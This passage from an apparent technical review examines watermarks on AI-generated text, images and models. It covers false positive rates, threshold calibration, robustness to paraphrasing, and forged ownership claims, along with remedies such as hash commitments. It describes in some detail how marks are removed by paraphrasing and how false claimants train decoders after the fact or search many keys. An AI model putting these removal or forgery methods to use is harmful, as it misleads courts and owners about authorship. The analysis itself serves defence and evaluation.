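| Bad signatures, using a much stricter threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Marked pictures found at the stricter threshold | 99.9% | 100% |

The averages agree with the derivation. The number of matching bits is a whole number, so a test cannot set the probability of a chance match to exactly 1%. For a 256-bit signature, the length VideoSeal uses, the lowest threshold that keeps this probability below 1% is 148 matches, which gives about 0.74%. Although the averages agree, more than one in ten of Stable Signature's random signatures were bad on at least one kind of picture.

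Designers can also try to remove the decoder's bias. Stable Signature does this by whitening the decoder's output, which means recombining its raw numbers so that the bits are balanced and unrelated on a sample of 1,000 unmarked photographs. On unmarked pictures from an image generator, one bit was still 1 in 68% of cases. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, rely on whitening for a different test, which keeps the signature fixed and assumes that the decoder's output on a random unmarked picture is equally likely to point in any direction. They call this assumption crucial and say it holds approximately for Stable Signature. Dao and colleagues found many more bad signatures on chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages than on photographs like those used for whitening.

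Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a learned text watermark, and the checks that designers have published are much weaker. For REMARK-LLM, Zhang and colleagues ran the decoder on unmarked text from four collections and compared its output with randomly generated signatures. Between 49.9% and 50.1% of the bits matched, which they present as evidence of the watermark's integrity. But by the derivation above, every decoder scores 50% on this check, even one that returns the same string for every text, so passing it is no evidence that a particular signature is safe.

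Abdelnabi and Fritz report that an average of 49.9% of bits match on real text. They also ran the significance test on real text and report a low false positive rate, which is more informative. Even for a fixed signature, an average of about 50% doesn't rule out frequent false positives. If half of all unmarked texts matched every bit and the other half matched none, the average would be 50%, but half of all unmarked texts would be wrongly identified as marked. An owner needs to know how often unmarked texts pass the threshold for the signature in use.

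*LaWa* (2024), which describes an image watermark, acknowledges that the bits from a trained decoder may not be independent, and counts false positives on one million unmarked photographs. With 48-bit signatures and thresholds above 33 matches, the false positive rate was lower than the formula for independent bits gives. But the rate is an average over 100 signatures, so a few of them could still have high rates.

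### Stricter thresholds and calibration

An owner can guard against a bad signature without knowing the decoder's bias. Dao and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which implies that a quantity that is never negative exceeds 200 times its average in at most one case in 200. If the false positive rate averages 0.0025% over all signatures, at most one signature in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%. The chance of drawing one of these bad signatures is at most 0.5%, and the chance of a false positive with a good one is also at most 0.5%, so the total is at most 1%. To promise 1%, the owner therefore sets the test's threshold at 0.0025%. Dao and colleagues prove that no looser threshold gives the same protection for every possible watermark.

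In the 20-bit example, this raises the requirement for a 1% test from 16 matches to 19, whose probability of 0.002% is just low enough. The stricter requirement has a negligible effect on detection for images with hundreds of bits, as the table shows. For 400 words of text, it reduces the share of marked texts found from 87% to 22% in the least detectable setting, though a longer document can make up for this loss.

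The owner can instead calibrate the threshold by running the decoder on a sample of unmarked texts, comparing the results with the actual signature, and setting the threshold so that only 1% of the texts pass. This deals with the problem of the fixed signature, but the threshold is valid only for texts like those in the sample. When Dao and colleagues calibrated on photographs and tested on others from the same collection, almost no signature was bad. On other kinds of picture, calibration more than doubled the worst share of bad signatures. Stable Signature's calibrated thresholds also became less reliable as the gap in age between the sample and newer photographs grew.

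Calibration needs a lot of data too. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of openly available watermarks, even a tester who sees no false positives needs 3,688 independent sources to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, showing that it is below 0.002% would take about 184,000 unmarked texts. For an ownership claim, these texts should resemble the evidence as closely as possible. They could be, for example, answers to the same questions from models unrelated to the owner's.

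### Repeated signatures and long texts

The derivation requires a separate coin toss for every bit that the test counts. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that when a document is longer than its signature, the owner can repeat the signature. Suppose that the owner tosses four coins, gets 1011, and writes it into each of five passages, and that the decoder always returns 1011 for unmarked passages. An unmarked document of five passages will then match on all 20 bits. The formula gives this match a probability of about one in a million, but the true probability was 1 in 16 because the owner tossed only four coins.

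No real decoder is likely to be that extreme, but passages from one document share a subject and a style, so a decoder may well read them similarly. The owner can avoid the problem by drawing 20 fresh bits for the five passages. Averaging the decoder's readings of the repeated passages, as the system's code page allows, leaves only four bits to compare, so the guaranteed p-value cannot be lower than 1/16.

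This matters for the strongest published figures for a learned text watermark. With 64 bits in 640 tokens, REMARK-LLM reached an average z-score of 7.12 out of a maximum of 8 for that length, or about 60 or 61 matching bits. Zhang and colleagues convert this to a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹³. If the owner drew all 64 bits at random, that p-value is sound and even conservative, since the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 60 matches. The result would also easily meet the stricter threshold for fixed signatures.

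Zhang and colleagues then project a z-score of 25.20 for the longest answers GPT-4 could write, which they put at 8,200 tokens. The p-value would be below 10⁻¹²⁹. Their longest marked texts had 640 tokens, so this is an extrapolation. If the decoder reads a share $a$ of the bits correctly, the z-score is

$$z = (2a - 1)\sqrt{n}$$

so it grows with the square root of the number of bits. A text of 8,000 tokens contains 12.5 blocks of 640 tokens. The square root of 12.5 is about 3.54, and multiplying by 7.12 gives 25.2. The projection thus treats the longer text as 800 separately drawn bits, with unmarked passages that match or fail to match independently of each other.

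If the owner instead repeats one 64-bit signature, the figure could be badly wrong. Suppose again that the decoder reads every unmarked block the same way. A random signature has about a 3% chance of matching at least 40 of the 64 bits in one block. Forty matches per block come to 500 out of 800 over the whole text, which gives a z-score of 7.07 and an apparent p-value of about 10⁻¹², even though the real chance of a match at least this good is about 3%.

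### Too many signatures, or one chosen too late

An owner who gives each customer a different signature compares every suspicious text with all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 customers with 20-bit signatures, and the owner accepts 17 matches. Each signature then accepts 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible strings, and 1,000 signatures together accept more strings than exist, counting overlaps. An unmarked text will match 1.3 customers on average. With $M$ random signatures, the probability of at least one chance match is

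$$1 - (1 - p)^M$$

where $p$ is the probability for a single signature. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, use this correction for keyed watermarks. In the example it comes to 72%, so most unmarked texts would incriminate somebody. Requiring 19 matches brings it down to 2%.

Larger customer lists need longer signatures. With 24,000 signatures, about as many as the fraudulent accounts Anthropic counted, 38% of unmarked texts would match at least one customer on at least 19 of 20 bits. Forty bits, which take 800 words, would be enough, because the chance that an unmarked text matches any of the 24,000 signatures on 36 or more bits is about 0.2%. In simulations by Fernandez and colleagues, a standard keyed watermark identified the right user for 69% of texts with ten users and 55% with 10,000. The texts averaged 149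 tokens, and the overall false positive rate was held at one in a million.

The same correction applies when the owner searches for the best place to read. If somebody has pasted a marked answer into a longer document, the owner may not know where the 80-word passages begin and may try all 80 possible starting points. This raises the chance of a false match at 17 of 20 bits from 0.13% to as much as 10%. The *TextSeal* detector, by Sander and colleagues, searches a document for marked stretches and raises the p-value to allow for the number of places it has tried.

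An owner can correct for repeated attempts only if they can be counted. If the owner decodes the competitor's text first and then announces the result as the signature, every bit will match and the formula doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the owner tries several decoders or trains one after seeing the evidence. A signature that encodes a company's name is a poor choice too, because it isn't random even if the owner chose it years earlier. An owner can avoid these problems by drawing the signature from a public source of randomness and cryptographically committing to both the signature and the decoder, as Adi and colleagues proposed for trigger sets.

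### How a keyed watermark gets its p-value

In the keyed Gumbel-max watermark, the p-value comes from the key. At each step, the key and the preceding few tokens determine a number $R$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The program picks the token with the largest value of $R^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives that token. Suppose "over", "across" and "above" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their numbers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The values are about 0.32, 0.70 and 0.03, so the program writes "across". Over random keys, each word is chosen with exactly the probability that the language model gives it.

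To check a text, the owner recomputes the number for each token in it and adds up

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A token with a high number adds a lot, 2.3 for "across" in the example. In unmarked text, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average. The sum then follows a known curve, the gamma distribution, which gives an exact p-value for any score. For 100 tokens, an unmarked text scores 100 on average, and a score of 150 has a probability of about 6 in a million. The normal curve would give 3 in ten million, about 20 times too low.

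Fernandez and colleagues showed that such errors matter in practice. They ran detectors with ten keys on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and found far more false positives than the z-scores implied. Using exact formulas reduced the discrepancy but didn't eliminate it.

The rest of the gap came from repetition. The formula assumes a fresh random number for each token, but the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers. One ordinary Wikipedia entry, mostly a list with repeated line breaks, received a p-value of 10⁻²¹ from a keyed detector for watermarks that favour part of the vocabulary. When Fernandez and colleagues counted each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once per text, the measured rates matched the formula in nearly every setting. Sander and colleagues did the same in TextSeal and checked their detector on a million unmarked passages.

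The exact p-value also assumes that the key is random and that the text came from a source without access to it. It is therefore an average over keys, just as a learned watermark's p-value is an average over signatures, and a particular key can have a higher false positive rate. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, up to 14.7% of Gumbel-max keys had false positive rates above 1.5%. Their version used only one preceding token to generate its random numbers. The word "the" occurs in almost every English text, so a key that happens to give high numbers to the words that often follow "the" raises the scores of almost all English texts.

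Using four preceding tokens reduced the share of bad keys from 10.4% to zero on ordinary web text and from 11.0% to 2.7% on Python code, but it also made the mark easier to destroy by editing. A keyed watermark with long contexts draws new random numbers for almost every phrase, while a learned watermark has no equivalent setting because its signature stays the same for every text.

A keyed watermark no longer gives an exact p-value if its owner scores the text with a trained network. Google's SynthID has two detectors. One averages the scores that the key gives to the tokens and uses a formula. The other, which Dao and colleagues suspect is the version in use, feeds those scores to a trained model and has to be calibrated. They calibrated it on web text for each of 1,000 keys, with the false positive rate set at 1%, and then tested it on unmarked Python code. Every key was bad, and keys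 flagged more than a third of the code on average. With the averaging detector, at most 5.1% of keys were bad on any collection of text.

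## Whether the mark survives editing

A significance test limits how often unmarked text will match the owner's signature, but the owner also needs marked text to keep matching after somebody edits it. If the mark breaks easily, the owner will often fail to detect marked text that has been edited. The owner will still seldom accuse the wrong party, because editing unmarked text leaves it unmarked.

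### Lost bits and damaged outputs

Replacing every word of a text removes any mark but also destroys the text, so robustness depends on how much of the mark an edit removes relative to how much it damages the output. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz set the ideal that nobody could remove the mark without changing the text so heavily that it became unusable. They measured every edit by the loss of bit accuracy and the increase in SBERT distance, a measure of changed meaning that they also used to judge the marking itself.

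Much editing has nothing to do with the mark, as when a website compresses and crops pictures or a writer shortens a chatbot's answer. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop at Google, distinguishes this ordinary handling from changes made to remove a watermark. An average over typical edits is a fair estimate of the effect of ordinary handling but a poor estimate of the effect of deliberate removal, because someone who wants the mark gone can look for the changes that harm it most and damage the output least.

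### Random changes and automatic clean-up

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested only automatic edits, which deleted 5% to 20% of the words at random or replaced them with synonyms. Bit accuracy fell by 0.05% to 6.5%, while the SBERT distance rose by 86% to 577%. Deletion damaged the mark slightly more than replacement because the synonym dictionary lacked some of the words that carried the signature.

A drop of 6.5 percentage points in bit accuracy can cause a larger drop in the share of marked texts that a significance test detects. Suppose bit accuracy falls from 97.04% to 90.5%, and the owner has five passages with 20 independently drawn bits in total. If the test requires 17 matches, the share detected falls from over 99% to about 88%. If it requires 19, the share falls from 88% to about 42%.

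Abdelnabi and Fritz also ran the marked text through a network trained to repair damaged passages. This lowered the full system's bit accuracy by only 1.93%, but it lowered the accuracy of a version without the discriminator and the fine-tuning stage by 47.92%, to about chance. That version had replaced ordinary words with rare names such as "Bunbury", which a network that has learned what normal text looks like can easily correct. The repairs also brought that version's text about 16% closer to the original. With the full system, they introduced new errors and increased the distance from the original by about 31%.

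A third version, with the discriminator but without fine-tuning, lost 5.21%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the discriminator, which was added to hide the watermark, not to make it robust. The clean-up network has little to correct when the changes are inconspicuous. It is less clear how far this protection extends, because the network was small and was trained on the same kind of Wikipedia text. A modern language model would notice clumsy wording that this network missed.

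### REMARK-LLM by type of edit

Zhang and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC) for REMARK-LLM instead of bit accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They trained REMARK-LLM on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested it on research abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten.

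| Edit | REMARK-LLM | Adversarial Watermarking Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting 6% of words | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Adding 6% more words | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Rephrasing by another model | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Marking again with a second system | 0.74 | 0.61 |

REMARK-LLM averages 0.85. The older system's scores are low partly because it transfers badly to these abstracts. Even before any edits, it recovered 84% of the bits in four-bit signatures and 62% in eight-bit ones. The standard keyed watermark did better than REMARK-LLM under deletion (0.96), addition (0.97) and rephrasing (0.92), and worse only under a second marking (0.68). Zhang and colleagues discount these results because the keyed text differed in meaning from the original, but that objection rests on their unequal comparison of the two methods.

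They also overstate what an AUC shows. They take an AUC of 0.90 to mean that 90% of texts can be classified correctly, but this doesn't follow because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all unmarked texts. For long texts, they convert an AUC of 0.85 under rephrasing into a z-score of 5.6. That is the z-score for a decoder that reads 85% of 64 bits correctly, so they appear to have treated the AUC as a bit accuracy. An owner making an accusation needs to know how many marked texts the test still finds when it almost never flags an unmarked one, and an AUC does not measure this.

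### What training on simulated edits can cover

REMARK-LLM scores best on deletion, addition and replacement, the three edits that Zhang and colleagues simulated in training. The loss rewards the decoder for withstanding only these edits, but some of that robustness may carry over to others. If an encoder spreads its signal over many words to survive deletions, the signal will probably also survive some rephrasing.

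The clearest measurements come from images. Li and colleagues compared two strong trained systems, MBRS and FIN, with their own untrained shallow decoder. The trained systems made fewer errors under JPEG compression, which they had been trained on. But under a moderate blur, which they hadn't been trained on, MBRS misread about 10% of the bits and FIN about 30%, while the untrained decoder read the signature almost perfectly.

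A designer could try to prepare a watermark for unknown edits by training another network to generate new distortions. Li and colleagues compared DADW, which does this, with their own untrained decoder on 30-bit signatures. When a picture was squeezed to half its width, DADW misread 32.9% of the bits and the untrained decoder misread none. After a mild colour shift, DADW misread 6% and the untrained decoder 27.7%. After a stronger colour shift, both did no better than guessing. Neither method handled every edit, although a person would still recognise the picture after all of them.

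Making a mark in images more robust also reduces image quality. When Li and colleagues deepened their untrained decoder from three layers to six, the marked images were much closer to the originals, but errors after JPEG compression rose from 4% to 40%. The deeper decoder is more sensitive, so it can detect a fainter mark but is also more affected by compression.

For text, the paraphrasing that Wong and colleagues simulated in training also helped a little against an edit that they did not simulate. Without it, the F1 score on marked text buried in human writing fell from 0.978 to 0.952. They could also buy robustness directly by pushing harder towards the favoured words:

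| Strength of the push | F1 after paraphrasing | Perplexity (unmarked text: 6.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.854 | 7.06 |
| 1.25 (their choice) | 0.916 | 7.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.962 | 8.57 |

Christodorescu and colleagues expected this kind of training to help learned text watermarks survive ordinary handling better than designed ones, but they knew of no study that had checked. Later evidence modestly supports this. The most robust keyed watermark that Wong and colleagues tested against their learned system uses one fixed list of favoured words. After paraphrasing, the learned system scored 0.916 on Llama2-7B and 0.945 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.909 and 0.942 for the fixed list. Its clearer advantage was in text quality, with a perplexity of 7.73 on Llama2-7B against 9.28. It also held up better when embedded in human text, scoring 0.978 against 0.873.

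### Paraphrasing by newer models

Zhang and colleagues rephrased their marked texts with T5-large, which has under a billion parameters and belongs to the same family as the model that REMARK-LLM uses to write the mark. They kept a rephrased version only if an automatic score rated it very close to the marked text, which excluded heavier rewriting. Abdelnabi and Fritz used random edits, a small repair network, and attacks built from a second copy of their own system, none of which rewrites a passage freely. These were reasonable choices between 2020 and 2023, but a current language model can reorganise a whole paragraph without losing its meaning, so an editor can now attack the mark with much less damage to the text. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that random edits had to ruin the text to weaken the mark, but that result depended on how crude the edits were.

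Xu, Jia and colleagues ran a harder test on their own system, in which two paraphrasers write sentences that stand for 0 or 1. On unedited news text, the system recovered 95.6% of the bits and detected 98% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. They then edited the marked texts in several ways, and repeated the test with a version whose decoder had also been trained on edited text.

| Edit | Bits read correctly | Marked texts found | Bits read, trained on edits | Marked texts found, trained on edits |
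|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 91.9% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| 20% of tokens replaced at random | 86.1% | 51.6% | 91.4% | 78.7% |
| Translated into Spanish and back | 82.1% | 67.4% | 90.0% | 78.1% |
| Paraphrased by Pegasus, an older model | 73.9% | 53.7% | 86.5% | 45.7% |
| Paraphrased by Llama2-7B | 71.4% | 43.9% | 84.9% | 36.8% |

Training on edited text increased the share of bits read correctly in every case. For the two paraphrasers, however, it reduced the share of marked texts detected. AUC rose at the same time, from 0.86 to 0.92 for Llama2-7B, so bit accuracy and AUC alone would not have revealed the decline. A few unmarked texts probably began to score high, which forced the threshold up, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

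The texts had only 128 tokens, or about 5.6 bits each, and longer texts would do better. A decoder that reads a share $a$ of $n$ bits correctly has a typical z-score of $(2a-1)\sqrt{n}$. To reach a score of 4, it needs about 19 bits at the unedited accuracy and about 88 bits at the 71.4% that remains after Llama2-7B paraphrases the text. The system writes one bit per 23 tokens, so the text must be about 2,000 tokens long instead of roughly 450. This assumes that errors are independent and that the paraphraser keeps the sentences in order. If it merges two sentences, every later bit moves up one place.

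Xu, Jia and colleagues also tested REMARK-LLM against these edits. After paraphrasing by Llama2-7B, it read 70.6% of four-bit signatures and 60.2% of eight-bit ones, compared with only 76.6% and 69.5% before. These results call for caution, because REMARK-LLM's four-bit accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.9% as the share of randomly replaced tokens increased from 5% to 20%, which suggests that something besides the edits affected the score.

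Text watermarks are generally vulnerable to paraphrasing. A marked text has to mean the same as the original, so the mark can only be in the wording or style, and another paraphrase changes both. In the extreme case, the paraphraser happens to restore the original unmarked text, in which no decoder could find a mark.

Editing also weakens keyed marks. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes one for language models built from many specialised sub-networks, and tests it against paraphrasing by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Detection fell to 34.9% of marked texts from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from a DeepSeek model. The test flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased the same way. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the marked text, whereas two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. Paraphrasing therefore removed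 much of the mark and kept most of the meaning. These percentages don't transfer directly to learned watermarks, because this design has an added weakness in that the positions carrying the mark depend on the exact tokens.

These paraphrasers have about seven billion parameters, far fewer than models a company could use today. Stronger ones would probably preserve meaning better while changing as much of the wording, but no published test seems to have tried them on a learned text mark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* dismisses learned marks on finished text as having low capacity or unreliable detection, partly because a copier can easily reverse the edits. Its experiments cover only keyed schemes, so they don't test this. The clean-up result for the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer is some evidence that reversal isn't easy, but only for a weak repair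 program.

### Deliberate removal and careless copying

A watermark that survives ordinary editing may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its mark survived standard paraphrasing but not a tool built to remove marks of that family. Christodorescu and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that no watermark can survive every change that preserves an output's quality.

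They reply that an imperfect mark can still be useful. Someone who marks personal photographs to discourage sharing doesn't need protection against experts, and neither does a developer who wants to keep its own model's outputs out of its next training set. Sometimes an edit that removes the mark also makes the copy useless. If mirroring a picture of a document removes its mark, that hardly matters, because nobody can use a mirrored document.

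The reply works best for copied text. The publisher in Zhang and colleagues' example, who sells a chatbot's writing, may paste in the answers with light corrections, either because it doesn't know about the mark or because rewriting everything would take up the time it hoped to save. The reply works less well for a company accused of distillation, which has money, engineers and a reason to expect a test. Paraphrasing millions of answers would cost the company some money, and a weaker paraphraser might spoil the reasoning it wanted to copy. Unless these drawbacks deter paraphrasing, the mark is most likely to identify the least careful copiers, and its absence is poor evidence that a text or model is original, as it was when further training had erased an inherited mark.

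Christodorescu and colleagues point to one use where removal doesn't matter. An owner who marks a legal document to prove later that it is genuine has no reason to remove the mark, and neither does anyone relying on the document. The danger is that somebody else could put the same mark on a document the owner never issued.

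## Rival claims and forged marks

A watermark is robust if it is hard to remove, and unforgeable if only the owner can produce evidence of ownership that a third party would accept. A robust watermark can still be forgeable, because someone else may be able to add a second watermark to the model without removing the first.

A forger might copy the owner's mark onto a text the owner never issued, perhaps to blame a chatbot's developer for it. In an ownership dispute, the bigger danger is that someone will claim another person's work by presenting their own mark in it. The two games that Adi and colleagues defined deal with such claims on models. The researchers also describe ownership piracy, in which a thief adds a mark to a model that already has one. Ideally the thief's mark would be easy to remove, but they left this requirement out of their theoretical construction because a method that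 makes marks impossible to remove would protect the thief's mark too.

### Two signatures on one text

For *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz trained their system twice, with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. They marked text with the owner's system, marked the result again with the rival's, and ran both decoders. The owner's decoder still read about 85% of the first signature's bits correctly, and the rival's read about 96% of the second's. They also tested a rival who has the owner's system, and one who tries to reverse the marking instead of adding to it.

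| What the rival does | System the rival holds | Owner's bits still read correctly | Change in distance from the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a second signature | A separately trained copy | about 85% | up 66% |
| Adds a second signature | The owner's own system | about 50% | up 23% |
| Reverses the marking | A separately trained copy | about 86% | up 11% |
| Reverses the marking | The owner's own system | about 55% | down 55% |

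Both signatures survive when the rival has a separate system because the two systems change different words. Each decoder reads the other system's text at close to chance, 51.8% and 53.2%. In one sample, the first system changed "positions at the Department" to "positions on the Department". The second system left that phrase unchanged but turned "put him in charge" into "put was in charge". The owner's own system, run a second time, often changes the same word again. It turned "of the television series" into "from the television series" on the first pass and "at the television series" on the second, which erased the first signal.

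Suppose a disputed text has ten passages, with 40 separately drawn bits in total for each party. The owner's decoder would match about 34 of the owner's 40 bits, which happens by chance about four times in a million. The rival's decoder would match about 38 of the rival's 40, which happens by chance less than once in a billion. Both results would pass any reasonable significance test.

Abdelnabi and Fritz thought a second mark harmless for tracing misuse, because their opponent wants to avoid detection and a second mark doesn't help with that. They add that people's own writing is mostly unmarked, and that the owner's decoder would score at chance on text that had never passed through the owner's system. This reasoning is sound for deciding whether a certain chatbot wrote a news article. In an ownership dispute, however, the rival can make the same argument about the rival's own decoder,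 so the two readings don't show which system came first.

The later signature was clearer in the test, which might indicate the order. But the two systems were about equally accurate, and a real rival could train a less accurate one. For models, further training gives a better clue. When Adi and colleagues added a second trigger set to a marked classifier and then trained it further, accuracy on the new set dropped sharply while the original set still worked. This test can't be used on a finished text, which cannot be trained further.

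Pictures and videos can also hold two marks. *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) reports that adding a second mark to unedited video lowered the first mark's bit accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the accuracy of one image mark fell to 72.3%. The paper aims for marks that coexist, which is useful when several companies want to label the same file, but in a dispute it lets each side detect its own mark.

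The owner's best reply to a rival claim is probably to produce a copy with only the original mark. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) argues that, for marks in a model's parameters, the owner can submit such a copy, while a thief who failed to remove the original mark can submit only a version with both. A company that saved its chatbot's answers could do the same with text. The argument works only if the thief cannot remove the first mark, and the table suggests that this depends on keeping the owner's system secret.

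### A decoder trained after the fact

A claimant can forge a match without changing the text. Suppose a rival publishes a 400-word article with no watermark. The claimant drew a 20-bit signature by tossing coins years ago and can prove it. The claimant cuts the article into five passages and trains a network to return the right four bits for each one. This is easy because even a small network has far more parameters than it needs to memorise 20 bits. The claimant then presents the network as the company's decoder. Its output matches all 20 bits, and the probability of that under the formula is about one in a million.

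The formula is wrong here because it assumes that the signature is independent of the string the decoder returns. The signature came from fair coin tosses, but the claimant built the decoder's output from the same tosses, so an unmarked text is certain to match.

A claimant can break the same assumption without any training by trying many decoders and reporting only the best. An unrelated decoder matches at least 17 of 20 bits about once in 776 tries, so a claimant who tests a thousand will probably find an apparently significant match. With the untrained image decoder of Li and colleagues, each try would take only a new seed number.

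A claimant could forge a mark by training an ordinary encoder and decoder with the rival's article among the training examples. The decoder would read the claimant's real marks, match at chance on other people's texts, and still return the signature for this one article, so a live demonstration would not expose the forgery. A judge could not find the exception by inspecting the decoder, because it would be spread across the parameters. A keyed watermark is harder to forge this way because the rule is public and the claimant can choose only the key, but a claimant who tried many keys could still find one that matches the article.

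The same kind of forgery works in practice on marks in a model's parameters. Yao and colleagues left a marked model unchanged, picked an arbitrary string, and computed a secret table that would yield that string when applied to the model. They recovered the forged strings with 100% accuracy under both the method that Nagai and colleagues used and a newer one.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

The obvious remedy is to make owners commit to their evidence before any dispute. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string, the hash, and nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash. An owner can publish a dated hash of the decoder and signature, then reveal the files during a dispute so that a judge can recompute the hash and compare. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing commitments on a time-stamped public board such as a blockchain. If an owner hashed a 20-bit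 signature alone, anyone could discover it by hashing all the million or so possible strings and seeing which one matches, so the owner should hash it together with the decoder or some secret random data. The commitment should also cover the threshold and the way the test divides a text into passages, since a claimant could otherwise try different settings until the test succeeds.

If the decoder's hash is older than the article, the claimant cannot have trained the decoder on it. But owners may need to update their decoders, as Zhang and colleagues did to read their image mark in copied networks, and each updated decoder needs a newly dated hash.

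When two signatures both verify on one text, the dates of the decoders do not settle the dispute, because both parties may have committed to their systems long before the text existed. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for models in which a third party timestamps each claim, and if two claims on one model both verify, the later one is void. This works reasonably well for a model because the developer registers the model itself. For text, the owner would also need to date the answers, because the decoder's date does not show who wrote a passage. A company could combine each day's answers into a single published hash and later prove that a given answer was included, and this record would be useful even without a watermark.

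Owners also have to register before thieves do. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined 16 methods for proving model ownership and knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

Liu and colleagues also found that timestamps do not stop claims prepared in advance. A false claimant can commit to a trigger set that many independent models will answer in the claimed way, then wait for a competitor to release one. In tests using the trigger-set method of Adi and colleagues, independently trained image classifiers, including Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, gave the claimed answers for between 68% and 99% of the images. The strictest thresholds that Liu and colleagues considered for this method were between 32% and 59%, so every claim succeeded.

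Adi and colleagues had proved that an attacker could almost never win such a game. Their proof assumes that an accurate model rarely makes the mistakes the attacker needs, and that it labels meaningless pictures at random. But accuracy is an average over ordinary pictures, and the claimants looked for unusual ones that models tend to get wrong in the same way.

Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in fingerprints, which identify a model by its existing behaviour without adding a mark. A claimant can choose test inputs so easy that all good models respond alike. With one method, this reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for actual copies. They propose requiring the fingerprint to encode a particular string of bits, not just be similar in both models, and report that this blocked all the false claims they tried. A learned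 watermark with a signature already meets that requirement, but a claimant could still train a decoder to return their signature for most ordinary product reviews, commit to it, and wait for a competitor's chatbot to write some.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could generate the evidence. This would suit a learned watermark, because its encoder accepts any signature. The owner would commit to the decoder, and the judge would then generate a random signature for the owner to embed. The owner could not have tailored the decoder to a signature that did not yet exist. However, every owner would have to deal with the judge for every model, although most will never have a dispute.

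### Neutral testers

Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that if several companies marked their text, a trusted third party could assign the signatures and share the encoders and decoders. A neutral party can also test a decoder on unmarked texts before accepting its output. This exposes the decoder that recognises product reviews, if the tests include reviews. It would miss a decoder that has memorised one article, so testing cannot replace a dated commitment.

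Liu and colleagues propose an equivalent trial for models, in which the judge trains several independent models and rejects any claim that fits all of them. They warn that a claimant could learn how the judge's models behave and prepare evidence that doesn't match them, so the judge should limit the number of claims or charge for them. A text judge would face the same risk, and would need to keep the trial texts secret and replace them often.

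The standards body MPAI describes a more formal test in its requirements for a neural network watermarking standard. The tester supplies the unmarked networks and the payloads (the bits to embed), so the developer chooses neither. The developer returns a marked version of each network for each payload. The tester then modifies all the networks, for example by pruning them or adding two to four further marks, runs the developer's detector and counts the errors.

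MPAI's method understates the false positive rate. The tester divides the number of false positives by the total number of networks tested, including the marked ones, which cannot produce a false positive. With nine payloads, only one network in ten is unmarked, so a detector that flagged every unmarked network would get a rate of 10% instead of 100%. Adding further marks in the test shows whether the first mark survives, but not how a judge should decide between two readable marks.

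### What opening the decoder gives away

A hash lets the owner keep the decoder secret until a dispute, when somebody has to run it. Anyone who then obtains a copy can check whether an edited text still carries the owner's mark, which helps with both removing the mark and imitating it. Abdelnabi and Fritz also want news platforms to hold copies of the decoder so that they can trace texts. The more platforms that have one, the harder it is to argue that only the owner could have produced a matching text. If a decoder leaks, the owner can train a new pair of networks, but texts published earlier keep the old mark and are good evidence only if the owner can show they existed before the leak.

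Trigger sets have the same weakness. Adi and colleagues accept it where an honest judge keeps the key secret. For public checks, an owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal one each time, but a model can hold only a limited number without losing accuracy. They also sketch an interactive proof that convinces a verifier without disclosing the trigger set. Cryptographic proofs would be harder to use against a decoder trained after the fact, because the proof would have to cover the training. Liu and colleagues considered such a proof for fingerprints and judged that including the training would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

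Another approach is to make the detector safe to publish. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes separate networks for writing and detecting a mark. The defence is that building the writing network from the detecting one is much harder than the reverse. This makes forgery harder but does not rule it out.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proves that its watermark is unforgeable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The method hides a digital signature in the text as the model writes it. Unlike the bit strings in learned watermarks, a digital signature can be computed only by the holder of a private key, though anyone can check it with the matching public key. The detector contains no secret, so the owner can show it to a judge or a competitor without revealing the private key.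 Learned text watermarks have little room for a digital signature, which typically takes several hundred bits. At four bits per 80 words, a 400-bit signature would need 8,000 words, plus more for the extra bits that correct reading errors.

### Tying the mark to a hash

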